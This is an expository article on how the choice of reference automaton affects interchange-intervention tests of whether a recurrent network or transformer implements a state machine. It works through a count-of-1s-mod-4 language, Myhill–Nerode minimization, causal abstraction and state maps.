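# Choosing the reference automaton when testing whether a neural network implements a state machine

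## Finite automata, equivalent machines and interchange tests

A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and is always in exactly one of finitely many states. According to *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Kleene and Minsky formalized it in 1956 partly as a discrete model of neural networks. Researchers now ask whether a network trained to sort strings into two classes does so by going through the states of a particular automaton. A common test overwrites part of the network's internal state partway through a string and checks whether the output changes as the automaton predicts. Many automata can perform the same task, and the test result can depend on which one the researcher chooses.

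### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, here always {0,1}. A string is a finite sequence of these symbols; the empty string ε contains none. Cutting a string in two gives a prefix and a suffix, so 10111 can be cut into the prefix 101 and the suffix 11. A language is any set of strings. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats a network that reads strings as a recognizer, which outputs 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others, and sets aside the probabilities that a language model normally produces. The automata below are also recognizers.

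A deterministic finite automaton has five parts, which *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) lists as follows: an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a start state, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state. Applying δ symbol by symbol extends it to whole strings:

δ(q, ε) = q, and δ(q, wa) = δ(δ(q, w), a) for a string w and a symbol a.

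The automaton accepts a string if it begins in the start state, reads the string and ends in an accepting state. It recognizes a language if it accepts exactly the strings in that language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton recognizes it. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so the state is all that the machine retains of a prefix. If two prefixes lead to the same state and any one suffix is added to both, the automaton accepts both resulting strings or rejects both.

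The example throughout is the language of all strings over {0,1} in which the number of 1s is divisible by 4. It contains ε, 000 and 10111, but not 1 or 11. The obvious machine for it is a counter with states q0, q1, q2 and q3. It starts in q0, which is also its only accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 moves the machine one step around the cycle q0 → q1 → q2 → q3 → q0.

An eight-state counter works on the same plan with a longer cycle, r0 → r1 → r2 → r3 → r4 → r5 → r6 → r7 → r0. It starts in r0, again ignores 0s, and has two accepting states, r0 and r4. On the string 10111 the two machines run like this:

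| Prefix read so far | ε | 1 | 10 | 101 | 1011 | 10111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Four-state counter | q0 | q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q0 |
| Eight-state counter | r0 | r1 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |

Both machines accept a string with four 1s. The four-state counter is back in its starting state, while the eight-state counter is halfway round its cycle, in a state that distinguishes four 1s from eight. That distinction never affects acceptance. After a string with n ones, the first machine is in state n mod 4 (the remainder on division by 4) and the second is in state n mod 8. The remainder mod 8 is 0 or 4 exactly when n is divisible by 4, so the two machines accept the same strings. Such machines are called equivalent in automata theory.

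A counter whose number of states is any multiple of 4, such as 12 or 16, also recognizes the language if every fourth state accepts. The extra memory need not be used for counting. A machine could store the count mod 4 and the last symbol it read, which also gives eight states but with different transitions between them. All of these machines are refined automata. They split states of the four-state counter and so keep distinctions that aren't needed to recognize the language.

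A machine with fewer than four states cannot recognize the language. For example, merging q0 with q2 and q1 with q3 gives the two-state parity machine, which records only whether the number of 1s is even or odd. This machine is coarser, meaning that it lacks a distinction needed to recognize the language. Both ε and 11 lead to its "even" state, so it must accept both or reject both, but the language contains ε and not 11.

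### A recurrent network as a state machine

A recurrent neural network also reads a string one symbol at a time, and it carries a vector of numbers from step to step. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use two functions to describe a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings. The function g takes the current state vector h and the next symbol x and returns the next state vector, g(h, x). The function f takes a state vector and returns "accept" or "reject". The network's initial vector corresponds to the automaton's start state, g to δ, and f to the set F. They call such a network a "deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine".

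The "possibly infinite" applies to idealized networks that compute with exact real numbers. On actual hardware each number has finitely many possible values, and so does the vector. Nowak and colleagues show that the details of the arithmetic can determine which languages a network can recognize. They study diagonal state-space models, which are recurrent networks in which each component of the state updates separately. With nonnegative multipliers and floating-point arithmetic, these models cannot implement a counter with an even modulus, such as the count mod 4 in the running example, but the same architecture can implement every such counter with unsigned-integer arithmetic. A finite automaton can still be too large to write out, since a state of 100 numbers at 16 bits each allows 2 to the power 1,600 bit patterns.

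A simple example is a network whose state vector (x, y) starts at (1, 0). Reading a 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and reading a 1 rotates it by 90 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The network accepts if x is greater than ½. Its vector visits four points on a circle, one for each state of the four-state counter. A second network rotates the vector by 45 degrees instead, so the vector visits eight points, and accepts if x is above 0.9 or below −0.9. Both networks classify every string correctly, so a researcher could not tell them apart from their outputs alone.

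A network's complete state after a prefix is everything in the network that can affect its later outputs. In the quarter-turn network, it is the pair (x, y). If a network has several recurrent layers, each with its own vector, the complete state consists of all those vectors, so Weiss and colleagues join them end to end and treat the result as one state. A site is the part of the network that a test reads or replaces. It may be the complete state, one layer, a few neurons, or a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of vectors that need not line up with individual neurons.

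### From automaton to causal model

To compare an automaton with a network by intervention, a researcher first recasts the automaton as a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. Interchange interventions require a model without loops, and the diagram of an automaton is full of loops. The remedy is to unroll it in time, with a separate state variable for every step. (Their own example of an unrolled procedure is bubble sort, a sorting algorithm that passes over a list again and again, which they write out with a fresh row of variables for each pass.)

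For strings of length n, the unrolled automaton has input variables X₁, …, Xₙ, state variables S₀, …, Sₙ and an output Y:

- S₀ is the start state.
- Sₜ = δ(Sₜ₋₁, Xₜ) for each step t from 1 to n.
- Y is "accept" if Sₙ lies in F, and "reject" otherwise.

An intervention overrides the value of one of these variables and recomputes the later ones from it. In the four-state counter's run on 10111, S₃ is q2. Setting S₃ to q0 instead makes S₄ equal to q1 and S₅ equal to q2, which changes the output from accept to reject. The network unrolls in the same way, with vectors H₀, …, Hₙ in place of the S variables and g in place of δ.

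A small model is a causal abstraction of a large one when it simplifies the large one faithfully, both in ordinary operation and under intervention. This always requires an alignment, which states which site in the network corresponds to which variable of the model and how to translate the site's values into the variable's values. The model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result for every change that the alignment covers. The first is to make the change in the network, let it run, and translate the result into the model's terms. The second is to translate the change first and carry it out in the model. The comparison ignores parts of the network that correspond to no variable.

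Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into a working method with three stages: propose a causal model, search for an alignment, and check the alignment by experiment. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. If so, taking the value at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) and inserting it into a run on (1, 2, 3) should yield 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. They contrast this with probing, which means training a small classifier to read a quantity off the network's activations. A probe measures only correlation, so it can succeed on information that the network never uses, whereas an intervention shows whether the value at that location affects the output.

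### An interchange intervention on the four-state counter

The operation in the addition example is an interchange intervention. It runs the network on one input, the base, while setting a site to the value it has on another input, the source. Suppose the hypothesis is the four-state counter, the network is the quarter-turn network above, and the aligned site for S₃ is the whole vector after three symbols. Let the base be 10111 and the source 11101.

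1. Run both machines on the source as far as its third symbol. After 111 the automaton is in q3 and the network's vector is (0, −1). Record both.
2. Run both on the base as far as its third symbol. After 101 they are at q2 and (−1, 0).
3. Make the swap. In the automaton, replace q2 with q3; in the network, replace (−1, 0) with (0, −1).
4. Continue with the rest of the base, the suffix 11. The automaton moves from q3 to q0 to q1 and rejects, which is the prediction. The network's vector goes to (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and since x is 0, the network rejects too.
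5. Compare. The outputs agree, and the trial counts as a success.

Both strings contain four 1s, so the network accepts each of them when no state is swapped. The rejection after the swap therefore cannot have been copied from either original run. It depends on both the state from the source and the suffix from the base.

Because a single agreement proves little, researchers run many such trials. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on training networks to match a given causal model, introduced interchange accuracy as the percentage of aligned interventions that produce the same output in both models. The table below shows five trials on the quarter-turn network, each with the swap after the third symbol. It includes only the source's first three symbols, because later ones do not affect the value at the site. The last two columns show the network's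 output when the site is the whole vector and when it is only the first coordinate, x, with y left as it was in the base run.

| Base (prefix + suffix) | Source prefix | State before → after swap | Automaton predicts | Whole vector swapped | Only x swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 + 11 | 111 | q2 → q3 | reject | reject | reject |
| 100 + 11 | 110 | q1 → q2 | accept | accept | accept |
| 000 + 01 | 111 | q0 → q3 | accept | accept | reject |
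| 110 + 00 | 000 | q2 → q0 | accept | accept | accept |
| 111 + 10 | 100 | q3 → q1 | reject | reject | accept |

Interchange accuracy is 5 out of 5 (100%) when the site is the whole vector and 3 out of 5 (60%) when it is x alone. In the third trial, for example, the base vector is (1, 0) and the source vector is (0, −1), so replacing x puts the network at (0, 0). No string takes the network to that point, and from there it can only reject.

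The percentage also depends on the choice of trials. In all five rows the predicted output differs from the network's ordinary output on the base string, so a swap with no effect would score zero. A test that covers all combinations of base state, source state and remaining number of 1s (mod 4) equally often is more lenient. On that test the first coordinate alone scores 52 out of 64, about 81%, and a swap with no effect scores 40 out of 64, or 62.5%, because most strings fall outside the language and "reject" is often the right answer. Geiger and colleagues allow for this dependence in their general definition, which averages over a distribution of interventions that the researcher specifies. They also point out that if base and source are always the same string, no swap changes anything and interchange accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy.

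A network can therefore be right on every string and still score badly. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* presents this as the measure's advantage over purely behavioural testing, since a low score can expose a network that reaches correct answers without following the proposed model. In the table, however, the low score results from the choice of site. The quarter-turn network does follow the four-state counter, but the site covers only half of its state vector, which is not enough to reveal this.

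*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search, which looks for a better site by using gradient descent to learn a rotation of the network's activations that places the variable in a chosen set of coordinates. In the paper's introductory example, a network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping a single neuron then gives the wrong output, but swapping a single coordinate after undoing the rotation gives the right one every time.

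### Which automaton to test against

The search for a site can run automatically, but the automaton must be supplied separately. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the label "what-then-where" for such methods, which fix a candidate algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) likewise notes that the researcher supplies the high-level model in causal abstraction analysis.

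The choice of reference model strongly affected the results of Geiger and colleagues' main experiment. They trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They then tested it against three causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so correctness on the task could not separate them. A model that computes the equality of each pair reached an interchange accuracy of 100% at the best site, barely above the 99% reached by a model that computes only the first pair's equality. A model that only stores the first object never exceeded 55%.

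Counting tasks raise the same issue. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of recurrent network, in a task where they had to produce as many response symbols as they had seen items. One candidate program kept a single count and a marker for the phase of the task, while the other kept separate counts for items and responses. When the items and responses used different symbols, the networks matched the single-count program better. Testing only the separate-count program would have given a lower score, which a reader might have taken as evidence that the networks had no number variables.

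A test of either network needs a reference automaton, the state machine whose predictions the network has to match. Several machines can recognize the same language, so "the number of 1s is divisible by 4" does not determine which one to use. For regular languages the usual candidate is the minimal automaton, which has the fewest states and is unique up to their names. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) relates the states of recurrent networks directly to it, and the learning algorithm that Weiss and colleagues use to extract automata from networks generates only minimal ones. In the running example, the minimal automaton is the four-state counter. But the 45-degree network is just as correct as the 90-degree one, and its states correspond one to one with those of the eight-state counter.

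## How the minimal automaton is defined, and what it depends on

The proof that the four-state counter is minimal uses a definition based only on the language and its strings. The same definition gives the minimal automaton for any regular language.

### Prefixes that no suffix separates

Take a language L and two prefixes u and v. A suffix w separates them if exactly one of the strings uw and vw is in L, and w is then a distinguishing suffix for the pair. If no suffix separates u and v, they are equivalent:

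u ~ v exactly when, for every string w, uw is in L if and only if vw is in L.

This relation is the Myhill–Nerode equivalence. Because w may be empty, a string in L is never equivalent to a string outside it.

In the running example only the number of 1s matters. Suppose u leaves remainder i on division by 4 and v leaves a different remainder j. Adding 4 − i ones to both completes u to a string in the language, but not v. If the remainders are equal, every suffix has the same effect on both prefixes. The equivalence therefore sorts all strings into four classes, and ε, 1, 11 and 111 can represent them. Three short suffixes are enough to separate all four:

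| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 | Suffix 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | reject | accept |
| 111 | reject | accept | reject |

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a language is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes. The minimal automaton then has as many states as there are classes, and it is unique up to the names of its states. For instance, the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s is not regular, because the prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on all fall into different classes. Appending n 1s to one of these prefixes gives a string in the language only if the prefix has n 0s.

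### From classes to states

The classes themselves serve as the states. Write [u] for the class of the prefix u.

- The start state is [ε].
- Reading a symbol a leads from [u] to [ua].
- The state [u] accepts if u is in L.

The transition rule is well defined because equivalent prefixes u and v lead to the same class after any symbol a. If a suffix w separated ua from va, then aw would separate u from v, which is impossible because they are equivalent. For the running language, the construction produces the four-state counter, with [ε], [1], [11] and [111] as q0, q1, q2 and q3.

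To see that no smaller automaton will do, take any deterministic automaton for L and suppose that two prefixes lead to the same state. The automaton then accepts the same continuations of both, so the prefixes are equivalent. Prefixes from different classes must therefore lead to different states, and the automaton has at least as many states as L has classes. It may have more. In the eight-state counter, two 1s lead to r2 and six 1s lead to r6, although the two prefixes belong to one class. (The same argument provides the map from a correct network onto the minimal automaton.)

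The minimal automaton is therefore unique up to the names of its states. If an automaton for L has exactly as many states as L has classes, each state corresponds to one class. The start state must be the one for [ε], L determines which states accept, and reading a in the state for [u] must lead to the state for [ua].

Paulson (2015), in *A Formalisation of Finite Automata using Hereditarily Finite Sets*, checked these results with the proof assistant Isabelle. He calls an automaton minimal if every state is reachable from the start state and no two states accept the same set of suffixes. This definition is convenient because it requires no comparison with other automata. He proves that any automaton with both properties matches the one built from the classes, state for state. The four-state counter has both properties, as the table shows. The eight-state counter lacks the second property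 because r0 and r4 accept the same suffixes.

### Partition refinement on the eight-state counter

A researcher who already has an automaton can find the minimal one by merging states. *Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) surveys the algorithms for doing this. The simplest is Edward Moore's, which starts with two blocks of states, accepting and non-accepting, and splits a block whenever the same symbol takes two of its states to different blocks. It stops when no block can be split further.

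Here is the run on the eight-state counter, with 0 to 7 standing for r0 to r7:

| Round | Blocks | Reason for the new split | Distinguishing suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {0,4}, {1,2,3,5,6,7} | 0 and 4 accept | ε |
| 1 | {0,4}, {3,7}, {1,2,5,6} | a 1 leads from 3 and 7 into {0,4} | 1 |
| 2 | {0,4}, {3,7}, {2,6}, {1,5} | a 1 leads from 2 and 6 into {3,7} | 11 |
| 3 | no change | | |

Reading a 0 leaves every state unchanged, so it never causes a split. In the third round, reading a 1 takes both states in {0,4} to {1,5}, both in {1,5} to {2,6}, both in {2,6} to {3,7}, and both in {3,7} back to {0,4}. No block splits, so merging the states within each block gives the four-state counter.

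After h rounds, two states share a block exactly when they agree on all suffixes of up to h symbols. Berstel and colleagues note that the number of rounds that change the blocks depends only on the language, and is at most n − 2 for a minimal automaton with n states. The four-state counter reaches this maximum because separating q1 from q2 takes a suffix of at least two symbols. A test of a network against a minimal automaton therefore needs suffixes of at most n − 2 symbols to tell any two of the automaton's states apart.

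For an automaton with n states and an alphabet of k symbols, Moore's algorithm takes time proportional to kn² in the worst case. John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm takes time proportional to kn log n. It keeps a list of block-symbol pairs that may still split other blocks. When a block splits, the algorithm checks each symbol, and if the old block's pair with that symbol is not on the list, it adds only the smaller part's pair. It can leave out the larger part because the old block and the smaller part together cause every split that the larger part could. *On the Hopcroft's minimization algorithm* (2007) attributes the time saved to this rule. Berstel and colleagues call the algorithm the fastest known for the general case as of 2010.

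### The outputs that the states must determine

The four classes of the running language follow from its definition, but that definition depends on the researcher's decisions about what the machine outputs, which strings count, and whether the machine has to be deterministic. Changing any of these decisions can change the minimal machine.

The minimal automaton depends on the required outputs, because two prefixes share a state when all later outputs agree. Suppose the machine must report after every symbol whether the string so far is in the language. It still needs four states, because every prefix is itself a string and the original definition already covers it. If it must instead report whether the number of 1s so far is even, the minimal machine is the two-state parity machine, which is too coarse to recognize the language. If it must report the count mod 8, the minimal machine is the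 eight-state counter.

Many experiments train networks on a different label, the set of symbols that may come next. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) defines a version in which the learner sees only strings from the language. For every prefix, the learner receives one bit per symbol, which is 1 if some string in the language continues the prefix with that symbol, and a separate bit for whether the prefix itself is in the language. In the running example, every prefix can be extended to a string with a multiple of four 1s, so both symbols are always allowed. A machine that outputs only the allowed-symbol bits therefore needs a single state. If it must also output the membership bit, it needs four states again.

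The allowed symbols can also be informative at only one point in a string. Bhattamishra and colleagues take an automaton that accepts only strings of length N and construct another whose labels are the same for all prefixes shorter than N. At length N, the bit for the symbol 0 equals the original automaton's accept-or-reject output. They use this construction to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the extra labels do not make learning automata feasible in general.

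In other tasks the allowed moves do determine the state, but only over longer continuations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is valid if its column has room. In the paper's example, two boards allow the same next moves, and the shortest suffix that separates them has four moves. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of states. Grouping prefixes by their current label would therefore merge nearly all boards. The same mistake on the four-state counter would merge q1, q2 and q3, since all three reject.

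Vafa and colleagues use the Myhill–Nerode idea to define two measures for trained models. The first tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second tests whether the model reproduces the suffixes that separate sequences leading to different states. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were valid, but both the measures and a reconstruction of the street map implied by the models showed that this map was far from the real one.

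### Reduced Mealy machines

A Mealy machine has states, a start state and transitions, but no accepting states. Each time it reads a symbol, it emits an output that depends on both the current state and the symbol, then moves to the next state.

This can change the state count. For example, a deterministic automaton for the strings over {0,1} that end in 1 needs two states, because whether it accepts depends only on its current state, which must record the last symbol. A Mealy machine needs only one state, because it can output "yes" on every 1 and "no" on every 0.

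A Mealy machine is reduced if every state is reachable and, for any two states, some continuation produces different outputs. These are Paulson's two conditions with sequences of outputs in place of acceptance. In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, proved that every transformer in a certain class has exactly one reduced Mealy machine, up to the names of the states. A transformer computes a vector at every position of a string, and its attention mechanism combines information from other positions. The class in question meets three conditions:

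- Every number in the network has one of finitely many values, however long the input is.
- The network receives no positional encodings, which are added signals about where in the string a symbol stands.
- Attention at each position covers only strictly earlier positions.

Two prefixes share a state of this machine if the transformer produces the same output vectors on every continuation. The machine is therefore minimal for the network's exact outputs, but not necessarily for the task. If two prefixes always lead to the same "accept" or "reject" decisions but to slightly different vectors, they are in different states. A researcher who uses the vectors only to read those decisions may be able to merge these states.

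The proof also implies that the machine can remain in a state but can never return to one it has left. Henry and colleagues express each output as a combination of the current symbol and conditions of the form "at some earlier position, such-and-such was the case". Once such a condition is true of a prefix, it stays true of every longer prefix.

That rules out the running example. On an unbroken sequence of 1s, a machine of this shape eventually stops changing state, and its output becomes constant. But the correct output is "accept" at every fourth symbol and "reject" at the others. No transformer in the class can recognize this language on inputs of every length, so the four-state counter would be the wrong reference automaton for any of them. The theorem does not cover transformers with positional encodings.

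### The strings on which the machine must be right

Defining the Myhill–Nerode classes requires a label, accept or reject, for every string. A task may leave some strings unlabeled because they never occur or because their label does not matter. Automata theorists call these don't-care strings, and an automaton that may either accept or reject them can need fewer states.

Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, study automata that separate two languages with no string in common. A separating automaton must accept every string in one language and reject every string in the other, but it may accept or reject any remaining string. In their example, the automaton must accept strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, a language whose minimal automaton has four states. If the only strings it must reject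 are those of odd length, two states are enough, because it can track just whether the length is even.

Something similar happens in the running example if the data omits strings whose number of 1s is even but not divisible by 4. The remaining strings are accepted if their number of 1s is divisible by 4 and rejected if it is odd, so the parity machine classifies them all correctly. A network trained on this data could merge q0 with q2 and still make no errors. It would then fail a test against the four-state counter, but only because of a distinction that its training never required.

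The minimal automaton may also not be unique. Suppose that only strings with at most one 1 count, and that the automaton must accept those without a 1 and reject those with exactly one. Two different two-state machines do this. The parity machine returns to its accepting state on a second 1, while the other machine stays in its rejecting state after the first 1. They disagree only on strings that don't count, such as 11.

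The reason is that the relation "no suffix separates them" no longer sorts prefixes into classes. Every continuation of 11 is a don't-care string, so no suffix separates 11 from either ε or 1. The empty suffix does separate ε from 1, so those two must stay in different groups. The prefix 11 can join either group, and each choice gives one of the two machines. Laumen and colleagues also describe two states that no suffix separates but that cannot merge, because merging them would force together other states that a suffix does separate.

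These complications make the smallest machine harder to find. Löding and Stachon (2022), in *On Minimization and Learning of Deterministic ω-Automata*, explain that merging equivalent states is ordinarily efficient and gives a unique result, but with don't-cares the minimal automaton need not be unique and minimization is NP-hard. According to *DFAMiner* (2024), Pfleeger proved in 1973 that the problem is NP-complete. No efficient general method is known, but small instances are often manageable. The algorithm of Laumen and colleagues solved 1,805 of 1,900 benchmarks, built from random automata with 4 to 23 states, within 200 seconds each. They also applied it to an online store that crashes when a customer removes an item after adding it twice. An automaton that accepts exactly the crashing inputs has 20 states, most of them for actions such as logging in and out. When irrelevant inputs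 could be either accepted or rejected, the algorithm found a much smaller automaton that describes only the bug.

A limit on length has the same effect. Among strings of up to three symbols, the running language contains only those without a 1, so a two-state machine that rejects as soon as it reads a 1 classifies them all correctly. Longer strings remove the ambiguity. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) observes that strings of length proportional to s are enough to identify the language of an automaton with at most s states.

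### Why the reference automaton should be deterministic

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same state and symbol. It accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Nondeterministic automata recognize the same languages as deterministic ones, but can need far fewer states. Take the strings over {0,1} whose tenth symbol from the end is 1. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which 1 is the tenth from the end and then count the nine symbols after it, which takes 11 states. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Berstel and colleagues cite a theorem that for any n and any N from n to 2ⁿ, some minimal nondeterministic automaton with n states has a minimal deterministic equivalent with exactly N states.

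For the running language, no states can be saved. An accepting path on 1111 is in some state after zero, one, two and three 1s. If any two of these states were the same, the automaton could skip the part of the path between them and accept a string of one, two or three 1s, which is not in the language, so all four states must be different.

The smallest nondeterministic automaton for a language is not always unique. Berstel and colleagues show two automata with different structures for the same language, both smaller than its minimal deterministic automaton. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard even when the alphabet has a single symbol. The smallest automaton is unique among those in which each state corresponds to some prefix, meaning that the suffixes accepted from the state are exactly those that complete the prefix to a string in the language.

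Even if the minimal nondeterministic automaton were unique, it would be poorly suited to an interchange test. The unrolled causal model computes each state variable from the previous state and the current symbol, but a nondeterministic automaton may allow several next states. The natural fix is to let the variable stand for the set of all states the automaton could be in. The current set and symbol then determine the next set, so the result is a deterministic automaton, and the advantage of having fewer states may be lost.

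## Why a network that tracks extra history still implements the minimal automaton

The 45-degree network passes through eight vectors, while the minimal automaton for the running language has four states. The network still implements this four-state counter, in the sense that a function from its vectors to the counter's states turns every run of the network into a run of the counter. Every deterministic network that classifies all strings correctly has such a function, whatever else it stores about the past.

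### The state map

Write h(u) for the network's complete state after the prefix u. As before, g is the function that updates the state and f is the function that reads a verdict from it, so h(ua) = g(h(u), a) for every symbol a. Assume that f(h(u)) is "accept" exactly when u is in the language L. The state map φ sends the state after u to the Myhill–Nerode class of u, which is a state of the minimal automaton:

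φ(h(u)) = [u].

In *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, Straubing and Weil (2010) prove that, for finite automata, this rule defines a function that reaches every minimal state and respects transitions. Their proof does not require the number of states to be finite, so it also covers a network with infinitely many possible vectors. The proof is given below, with a final step added to show uniqueness.

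1. The map is well defined. The rule would fail if two prefixes from different classes led to the same network state. But if h(u) = h(v), then h(uw) = h(vw) for every suffix w, because the network is deterministic, so it gives the same verdict on uw and vw. Both verdicts are correct, so no suffix separates u from v, and they are in the same class.
2. The map covers every minimal state, because each class [u] is the value of φ at h(u).
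3. The map commutes with reading a symbol: φ(g(h(u), a)) = φ(h(ua)) = [ua] = δ([u], a) = δ(φ(h(u)), a). Updating the network and then applying φ gives the same result as applying φ and then updating the automaton.
4. The map is unique. Let ψ be another map that sends the network's initial state to [ε] and commutes with reading a symbol. If ψ and φ agree on h(u), they agree on h(ua), because both values equal δ([u], a). They agree on the initial state, so they agree after every prefix.

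The map also preserves acceptance, since the network accepts after reading u exactly when [u] is an accepting state. *Tree Automata* (Gécseg and Steinby, 2015) includes uniqueness in its version of the theorem, which requires every state of the larger machine to be reachable.

The first step requires correctness on all strings, not just on u and v. The two-state machine that rejects as soon as it reads a 1 is right on all strings of up to three symbols, but 1 and 11 lead to the same state although they belong to different classes. The rule would have to send that state to both q1 and q2. The error appears when 11 is appended to both strings, because the machine rejects 111, which is right, and 1111, which is wrong.

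A finite set of test strings can establish correctness on all strings only if the number of states is limited. Straubing and Weil prove the bound on distinguishing suffixes for any automaton, minimal or not, so it can be used to build a test. The test treats a network with n reachable states and a minimal automaton with k states as a single machine with n + k states, and compares their start states. If the network is right on all strings of up to n + k − 2 symbols, it is right on every string. For the two-state machine above, the limit is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 symbols, which is the length at which it first fails. For a network known to have eight states, ten symbols are enough, which means 2,047 strings. For a network with 2 to the power 1,600 possible states, the bound has no practical use, and correctness must either be proved or be assumed with support from tests on long strings.

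The theorem also determines the outcome of every whole-state swap. If a test puts the network into the state h(v) and then feeds it the suffix w, the network ends in h(vw) and accepts exactly when vw is in L. The minimal automaton, moved to [v] and given w, accepts under the same condition. A correct network therefore has an interchange accuracy of 100% on whole-state swaps against the minimal automaton, however much extra history its state contains.

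### From eight states to four

In the eight-state counter, φ maps the remainder mod 8 to the remainder mod 4. The table also shows which way the 45-degree network's vector points in each state.

| Minimal state | States of the eight-state counter | Direction of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | r0, r4 | 0°, 180° |
| q1 | r1, r5 | 45°, 225° |
| q2 | r2, r6 | 90°, 270° |
| q3 | r3, r7 | 135°, 315° |

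φ commutes with reading a 1. For example, reading a 1 moves the counter from r7 to r0, which φ sends to q0. Applying φ first sends r7 to q3, and reading a 1 then moves q3 to q0. The other seven states work the same way, and reading a 0 changes neither machine's state.

Each minimal state corresponds to two opposite points on the circle, so φ must give the same output for (x, y) and (−x, −y). Doubling the angle does this. The rule is (x, y) → (x² − y², 2xy), and it maps the 45-degree network's eight vectors to the quarter-turn network's four. It is short but not linear. No straight line separates the two vectors for q0 from the two for q2, because the segments joining each pair cross at the origin. A linear probe would therefore fail to recover the counter's state, even though the network implements the counter.

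### Three shuffled cups

In the counter, the extra history is just a longer count. In a shuffling game, it is a different kind of information. Three cups A, B and C stand in a row, with a ball under A on the left. The symbol a swaps the left and middle cups, and b swaps the middle and right cups. The language contains every sequence of swaps that ends with the ball on the left.

The minimal automaton has three states, one for each position of the ball. The empty suffix separates left from the other two positions, and the suffix a separates middle from right. Now take a network that tracks the order of all three cups. It has six states:

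| Order of the cups | After a | After b | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | BAC | ACB | left |
| ACB | CAB | ABC | left |
| BAC | ABC | BCA | middle |
| CAB | ACB | CBA | middle |
| BCA | CBA | BAC | right |
| CBA | BCA | CAB | right |

The state map keeps the position of A and discards the order of B and C. When two orders put the ball in the same position, its next position after any given swap is the same for both. For example, the swap a turns ABC into BAC and ACB into CAB, and the ball is in the middle in both results.

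The ball's next position depends only on its present position and the swap, so a machine can drop the order of B and C and still follow the ball. But how a swap changes the order of B and C does depend on where the ball is. The swap a reverses their order only when the ball is on the right, because only then does it exchange the two empty cups. If the game instead accepted only those shuffles that return all three cups to their original places, the six-state machine would itself be minimal, because all six states would be necessary.

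### Common refinements

Refined automata can store many kinds of extra information. The table lists five constructions, with their size for the running language.

| Construction | What the state stores | Number of states | How φ finds the minimal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | the whole prefix | infinite | count its 1s mod 4 |
| State with recent symbols | the count mod 4 and the last symbol | 8 | drop the symbol |
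| Transformation monoid | how the prefix would move each of the four states | 4 | apply that function to q0 |
| Duplicate states | the count mod 4 and a copy label, as in the count mod 8 | 8 | drop the label |
| Cascade | the two binary digits of the count mod 4 | 4 | combine the digits |

In the prefix tree, every prefix has its own state. *Automata Minimization* (2017) calls the machine built on all strings the initial automaton. A network that copies each symbol into memory, and counts the 1s only when it has to give a verdict, is a machine of this kind. Like any other correct network, it has a state map onto the four-state counter, but trivially, because no two prefixes share a state and the first step of the proof has nothing to rule out. The function f does all the counting. The theorem is therefore too permissive for anyone who wants "implements the automaton" to mean that the network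 updates a count as it reads. It places no limit on how complicated φ may be, so a researcher who wants to exclude such a network has to add a requirement, for example that φ be simple or that the state occupy a particular site.

Storing recent symbols is a natural design for tasks about patterns. Straubing and Weil compare two automata for the strings over {a, b} that contain aaa. One tracks the last two letters, and the other, which is minimal, tracks the number of consecutive a's just read. The prefixes bab and abb lead to different states of the first automaton, but no suffix separates them, because the current run of a's is zero after both.

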